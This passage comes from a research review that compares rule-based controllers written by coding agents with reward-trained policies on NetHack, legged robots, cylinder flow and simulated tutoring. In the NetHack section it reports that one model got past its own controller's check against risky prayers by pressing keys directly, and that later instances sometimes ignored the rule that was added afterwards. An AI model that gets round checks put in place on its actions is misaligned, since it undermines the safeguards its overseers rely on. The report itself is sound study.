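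Of the six models, only Claude Opus 5.5 improved reliably. Its average score rose from about 2,000 in the first three rounds to about 5,800 in the last five. Two of the other models ended with lower scores. The amount of code doesn't explain the difference. After ten rounds, Claude Opus 5 had written 8,237 lines of tools and averaged 1,919, while Opus 5.5 had written 2,713 lines and averaged 9,015 on the same ten games.

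That average was unusually high, and three of the ten games supplied 69% of the points. Each model also went through the process only once. Opus 5.5 had a large lead before it wrote any tools, so part of its final score reflects how well it already played.

Opus 5.5's code came to include rules like those in AutoAscend. In NetHack, prayer can heal a character who is in serious trouble and hasn't prayed recently. In an early game, Opus 5.5 dug down to level 11 with an inexperienced character, prayed at the wrong time and died with a score of 576. Its controller had a check against risky prayers, but the model had bypassed it by pressing the keys directly. The model then added a rule to pray only through the controller. In a later game, it waited until the check allowed a prayer, recovered from 8 hit points to full health and went on to score 25,822. Later instances of the model still sometimes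 ignored the rule and died.

A controller that a model writes for itself can also fail as rigidly as one written by people. GPT-5.6 Sol's route planner treated an open door as a wall, because the two can look the same on the text screen. The model declared the level sealed and finished the game with 119 points. Opus 5.5's controller got stuck at the same door, but the model used the game's own travel command to get past it and eventually scored 15,718.

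Revising programs after each set of games is a form of learning from experience, but not reinforcement learning in the usual sense. It avoids the interference between weights that damaged the clone, because a rule for deep levels stays in its file while the model works on the first level. A revision can still delete or break the rule, and a later game may not use it. Singh and colleagues did not run AutoAscend, the 2021 bot, on the same games, so it is unclear how close Opus 5.5's controller came to matching it. In the original challenge, one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000.

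## Walking robots, fluid flow and simulated teaching: how hand-written controllers themselves hold up

A faithful clone of a hand-written controller tends to fail where the controller fails, so anyone planning to make one should know how well the controller copes with changed conditions. In the earlier cases, a rule-based driver extended from PDM-Lite lost hardly any performance in altered scenes, while four congestion rules lost 17 to 30 percentage points of link utilisation under adversarial bandwidth. Three further studies compare explicit rules with reward-trained policies on walking robots, fluid flow and simulated students. In the first two, coding agents (language models that can write, run and debug programs by themselves) wrote the rules.

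### How ControlHarbor grades a controller

In *ControlHarbor*, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave three Claude models 44 control tasks on 13 simulated systems, from a pendulum to a line of 20 vehicles. The hardest systems include a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid. In each session, an agent had one hour to write a single Python file that turns measurements into motor commands. The rules banned neural networks and gradient-based learning, so that an engineer could read the result.

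The grader runs the controller from 40 random starting situations the agent has not seen, and the controller must reach the task's target in at least 90% of them. On the humanoid, the target is to move 3, 8 or 15 metres without falling. In the robustness tasks, the controller must reach 90% under each of several changes separately, including a torso 20% heavier, 30% less friction, motors 20% weaker, 10% more gravity and, on the humanoid, a push of 75 newtons. Some tasks add noisy measurements and a one-time-step delay in the commands, or a push of 100 newtons. Others require at least 90% of the average reward, or return, that a reward-trained policy earns on the same machine.

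The agents could run the official test on only five starting situations of their own. A controller that succeeds 70% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of passing all five. Of the 115 sessions that failed, 42 had reached the 90% mark in the agent's last test.

### The SIMBICON walking rule

On the legged machines, the agents' most common choice was SIMBICON, which they used in 71 of 199 sessions and passed with in 43. Yin, Loken and van de Panne (2007), in *SIMBICON*, designed this rule for animated characters. It has three parts:

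1. The body cycles through target poses, two for each step. In the first, the free leg lifts for a fixed time. In the second, it moves down until the foot touches the ground, and then the legs swap roles. Every joint except the standing hip acts like a damped spring that pulls towards its target angle.
2. The torso and the free leg's hip have target angles relative to the world, not to the neighbouring body part. The standing hip supplies the torque that keeps the torso at its target.
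3. The free leg's hip target shifts continuously to keep the body balanced:

θ = θ₀ + c_d·d + c_v·v

θ₀ is the hip angle in the target pose, d is the horizontal distance from the standing ankle to the body's centre of mass, and v is the centre of mass's speed. With invented values of 0.5 for c_d and 0.2 for c_v, the controller raises the hip target by 0.05 + 0.1 = 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, when the body is 10 cm further forward and moving 0.5 m/s faster than usual. The leg then swings further forward and stops the fall.

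Yin and colleagues pushed a two-dimensional figure weighing 90 kg for a tenth of a second at ten points in its walking cycle. It always recovered from forward pushes of up to 600 newtons, enough to change the body's speed by about 0.7 m/s. With the poses for skipping, the same rule withstood only 40 newtons, so its robustness depends heavily on the gait. A figure could also trip on stairs, because the rule gets no information about a step until the foot reaches it.

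### Fast controllers that fall and slower ones that don't

When a task required only speed and a high return, agents met the target on all three legged robots. They did so in only one of nine sessions on the hopper and three of nine on each of the others. The best humanoid controller earned a return of 6,315, compared with 5,579 for a policy trained with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It also covered 15 metres, which the SAC policy never did.

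Wei and colleagues then took 17 controllers that had met these targets and tested them under the changes from the robustness tasks. With motors 20% weaker, 16 controllers failed every attempt, and the other succeeded in 69% of attempts. On the humanoid, five of six controllers failed every attempt with the 75-newton push. A slower SIMBICON controller, which earned 69% of the reward-trained policy's return on the walker, succeeded in every attempt under all four changes used for the walker.

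Policies trained by reward in only one setting were brittle too. On the hopper, such a policy fell every time under two of the four changes. The humanoid's SAC policy succeeded in 62.5% of attempts with weaker motors and 5% with noise and delay. Most of the fast controllers for the hopper and walker were simple linear formulas whose coefficients the agents had found by automated search. That search is also a kind of reward optimisation, which suggests that the brittleness comes more from tuning for one version of the machine than from using a neural network.

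The table shows how the humanoid controllers performed when robustness was part of the task. The last column covers policies trained with randomised physics.

| Humanoid task | Agent sessions that passed | SAC, one setting | SAC, randomised physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m under four physics changes | 6 of 9 | Failed | Passed |
| 8 m and a high return under five changes | 2 of 9 | Passed | Failed |
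| 3 m under physics changes, and with noise and delay | 3 of 9 | Failed | Narrowly failed |
| 3 m with 100-newton pushes | 0 of 9 | Failed | Passed |
| 3 m under physics changes, and with noise, delay and pushes | 0 of 9 | Failed | Narrowly failed |

The ordinary SAC policy's pass in the second row means little, because Wei and colleagues kept only changes that this policy could already handle. The two agent-written controllers that passed there, both SIMBICON designs, also succeeded in at least 94% of attempts with motors 20% weaker, compared with 62.5% for the SAC policy. Their returns, 6,027 and 5,624, were slightly higher than the SAC policy's 5,579. On the humanoid, these readable controllers therefore matched the reward-trained policy on speed and were more robust to weaker motors.

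That did not happen on the other legged machines. The best hopper controller that was both fairly fast and robust reached only 75% of the reward-trained policy's return. A simulated lunar lander was much easier. All six sessions produced a controller that matched the reward-trained policy's return and landed under changed physics.

The comparison favours the agents in two ways. They had nine attempts at each humanoid task, while each reward-trained policy came from a single training run. Their instructions also listed the changes, so they could design for them, while the policies trained in one setting had no exposure to those changes during training. The test of the 17 fast controllers comes closer to testing unexpected conditions, and the agents' designs did badly on it.

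### What domain randomisation bought and cost

Domain randomisation changes the simulator's settings during training, for example by drawing new values for friction and motor strength in every episode. J_m(π) is the expected reward of policy π on version m of the machine. Ordinary training maximises J_m(π) for a single version, while domain randomisation maximises its average over all versions.

ControlHarbor requires success on every version, which a high average doesn't guarantee. In a hypothetical example, policy A succeeds every time on four versions and 60% of the time on a fifth, while policy B succeeds 91% of the time on all five. Training for average success would favor A, which averages 92%, but only B would pass the test.

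In these experiments, domain randomisation made the walker and humanoid policies robust to the physics changes at a slow walking pace. It also raised the humanoid's success rate under 100-newton pushes from 60% to 95%, while the best agent-written controller, a SIMBICON design, reached 67.5%.

Randomised training also made the policies slower. The randomised walker policy's return fell below 90% of the ordinary policy's. A randomised humanoid policy covered 8 metres in 58% to 95% of attempts, depending on the change. Another, also trained with noise and delay, walked at only 0.3 to 0.4 m/s when those were present. The randomised hopper policy passed no test even after two million training steps, but this is weak evidence against the method because it may have needed more tuning or another training run.

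### A flow controller and two reward-trained policies in the same states

When a fluid flows past a cylinder, vortices break away from alternating sides and increase the drag. A controller can weaken them with small jets on the cylinder. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) includes this task among its 13 simulated problems. The coding agents had the same number of simulation steps as reinforcement learning, and their best controllers matched or beat the best reinforcement learning policy on ten of the 13 problems.

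The cylinder rule combines the sensor readings into one number s, a rough measure of the sideways force. If Δs is the change in s since the last step, the action is

−0.199·(s + 1.45·Δs)

The rule therefore opposes the force and its latest change. The rule is easy to read, but the many weights that turn the sensor readings into s were fitted, so an engineer could not easily have written the whole controller by hand.

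Garnier and colleagues collected 400 observations from random actions, the rule and reward-trained policies, and computed what each controller would do in every one. Actions range from −1 to 1. The average differences were:

| Controllers | Average difference in action |
|---|---|
| PPO policy and SAC policy | 0.17 |
| PPO policy and rule | 0.29 |
| SAC policy and rule | 0.34 |

The PPO policy's action was within 0.05 of the rule's in 21.75% of the states, and the SAC policy's in 14.5%. The PPO policy and the rule agreed more once the controlled flow had settled into a regular pattern, and less at the start of a run and in states reached by random actions, which are far from those either normally produces. Garnier and colleagues conclude that the two use compatible strategies and differ mainly outside familiar states. That may be true, but the two reward-trained policies are closer to each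 other than either is to the rule. It would also help to know how far the actions of a controller that does nothing are from the rule's, since 0.29 is a large difference if the rule's actions are usually small.

The PPO policy acted more like the rule than the SAC policy did, but it was less robust. Training episodes lasted 80 steps, and in a 400-step test the PPO policy lost stability soon after step 80, while the rule and the SAC policy remained stable. A clone's average error on a fixed set of states could similarly be a misleading measure of its robustness.

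The rule also had limits. When Garnier and colleagues applied it unchanged to a faster, less regular flow, it scored −0.62. A further search by the agent raised the score to 0.24. A controller for a falling liquid film needed only four new constants when the number of jets rose from five to ten. These results show that an agent can repair a controller fairly easily, but they don't show whether a reward-trained policy would have lost more without retraining.

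In another experiment, agents wrote controllers for a heated fluid with fewer and fewer sensors. The controllers' performance stayed almost the same when sensor readings were cut from 192 to 48, and fell only with 12. Reward-trained policies declined gradually. Because the agents started a new search each time, the experiment measures how well they can design controllers with few sensors, not how well an existing controller works when sensors fail.

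### A tutoring rule and a deep Q-network in harder classes

*Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated course in which a program decides when to tutor a student. The reward combines the student's grade, a bonus for passing and remaining free time, so tutoring a student who would have passed anyway loses reward.

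The hand-written rule tutors the student until their estimated mastery reaches about 85%, somewhat above the 75% pass mark. It also improves the student's study skills when that seems useful, and gives a quiz when the mastery estimate is too uncertain. The reward-trained policy is a deep Q-network, a neural network that picks the action with the highest estimated future reward.

Jiang and colleagues trained one network on a typical class and another on a class of half strong and half weak students. They then tested both, along with the rule, on three classes. The pass rates were:

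| Test class | Rule | Network from the typical class | Network from the half-weak class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 99.6% | 96.4% | 99.9% |
| Half strong, half weak | 99.6% | 71.4% | 99.5% |
| One quarter strong, three quarters weak | 98.6% | 58.2% | 99.0% |

In the hardest class, the first network's relative drop was 40%, while the rule's was 1%. A separate statistical model estimates each student's mastery, and replacing it with one fitted to a different class made little difference, so the weakness lay in the network's policy. About 80% of students in a typical class pass without help, so the network probably learned to leave students more free time. This works well in a typical class but not when most students are weak.

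The network trained on the half-weak class did well in every class, so reward training doesn't have to be brittle. But in the typical class it earned about 3% less reward than the network trained on that class, because it took up more of the students' time. As on the humanoid, preparing for harder conditions somewhat reduced performance in easier ones.

The comparison with the rule wasn't quite equal, because the scores match those of a network that could not give quizzes, while the rule could. The lack of quizzes may have contributed to the failure but can't explain it alone, since the second network also did without them. Training was also unstable, and Jiang and colleagues picked the best network from each run by its results during training, so another run might give a different drop.

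### The missing clones

None of these studies cloned the explicit controller and tested the clone under the same changes. ControlHarbor would suit this test because Wei and colleagues released both the simulations and the controllers. One could clone its fast humanoid controller, which falls when the motors are weakened, and a SIMBICON controller, which stays up. With weaker motors, an accurate clone of the fast controller should also fall. If the SIMBICON clone fell, the copying would be to blame, because the original controller survives the same change.

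Each controller would need two clones, one trained on recordings from the unchanged machine and the other on recordings with randomised physics. A study could then compare the first clone with SAC trained in one setting, and the second with SAC trained under domain randomisation. Comparing all four would separate the effect of varied training conditions from the effect of the reward.

Pushes might be especially hard for a clone of SIMBICON. During undisturbed walking, d and v follow nearly the same cycle at every step, so a clone could predict the hip angle from the rest of the pose and walk well until it is pushed, having hardly learned the balance rule. The teacher's formula is linear, so its correction grows with the disturbance, even beyond the sizes anyone has tried. A neural network may not extend the pattern this way. The clone would also need a memory or a clock, because SIMBICON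 holds the first pose of each step for a fixed time.

In the fluid experiment, one could clone the cylinder rule from runs of 80 steps and test whether the clone stays stable for 400 steps. In the teaching experiment, a clone trained on a typical class would have few examples of weak students. It could learn the rule's 85% threshold or only how much tutoring most students received, and one could tell which by testing it on the harder classes.

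### When an agent can revise the controller

Weng (2026), in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, argues that engineers gave up on many hand-written rules because maintaining them took too much work, and that coding agents reduce this work. In one experiment, an agent wrote a controller for a simulated four-legged robot. Its first rhythmic gait scored 2,291, and adjustments raised the score to 3,162. After the agent added short-range planning in a copy of the simulator, the score passed 6,000, which is typical of deep reinforcement learning. The planning relies on an accurate model of the robot, so a change in the robot's weight or motors could make the plans wrong.

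ControlHarbor also provides evidence that revising a controller is easier than writing one from scratch. On the humanoid's 15-metre task, agents passed in two of ten sessions when they started from scratch and in seven of nine when they started with a controller that could already cover 8 metres.

Revisions can also make a program worse. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models write programs for 12 competitive games and play them against 1,920 archived human-written programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached first place in six games. Across all models, first places were much rarer in games with more complex rules. In one game, GLM-5.3 improved its program from rank 41 to rank 2, but some revisions along the way dropped it to ranks 43 and 46, and the model had to restore an earlier version. Tripling the number of test matches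 in four difficult games improved the best program in only two of them.

The agents could test up to 16 versions against the full set of opponents, and Yang and colleagues counted the best result, so these rankings don't show how the programs would do against new opponents. Opponents that the agents never faced during development would be a better test of robustness.

Correcting a flawed teacher before cloning it is more practical when the teacher takes little effort to revise. An agent could change the rule, check that it still works in the old conditions and record new demonstrations. Weng suggests a similar approach, in which programs turn new experience into training data for neural networks, but has not tested it.

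Cloning the controller may sometimes be unnecessary. The reference controllers in ControlHarbor ran 2 to 40 times faster than the reward-trained networks, so cloning them would not save time the way cloning strong branching did. A clone could still be useful if the robot has only a camera, since the controllers for the legged machines read the body's state directly. It could also replace slow planning like that of the four-legged robot.

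Someone still has to decide which changes the controller must handle. In ControlHarbor, agents reliably produced robust designs only when the task required them. Agents can also write code that works only in the situation they tested. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, one of Weng's agents scored 400 points with a sequence of 86 preset manoeuvres that barely depended on what was on the screen. A policy cloned from that program would learn the same fixed route.
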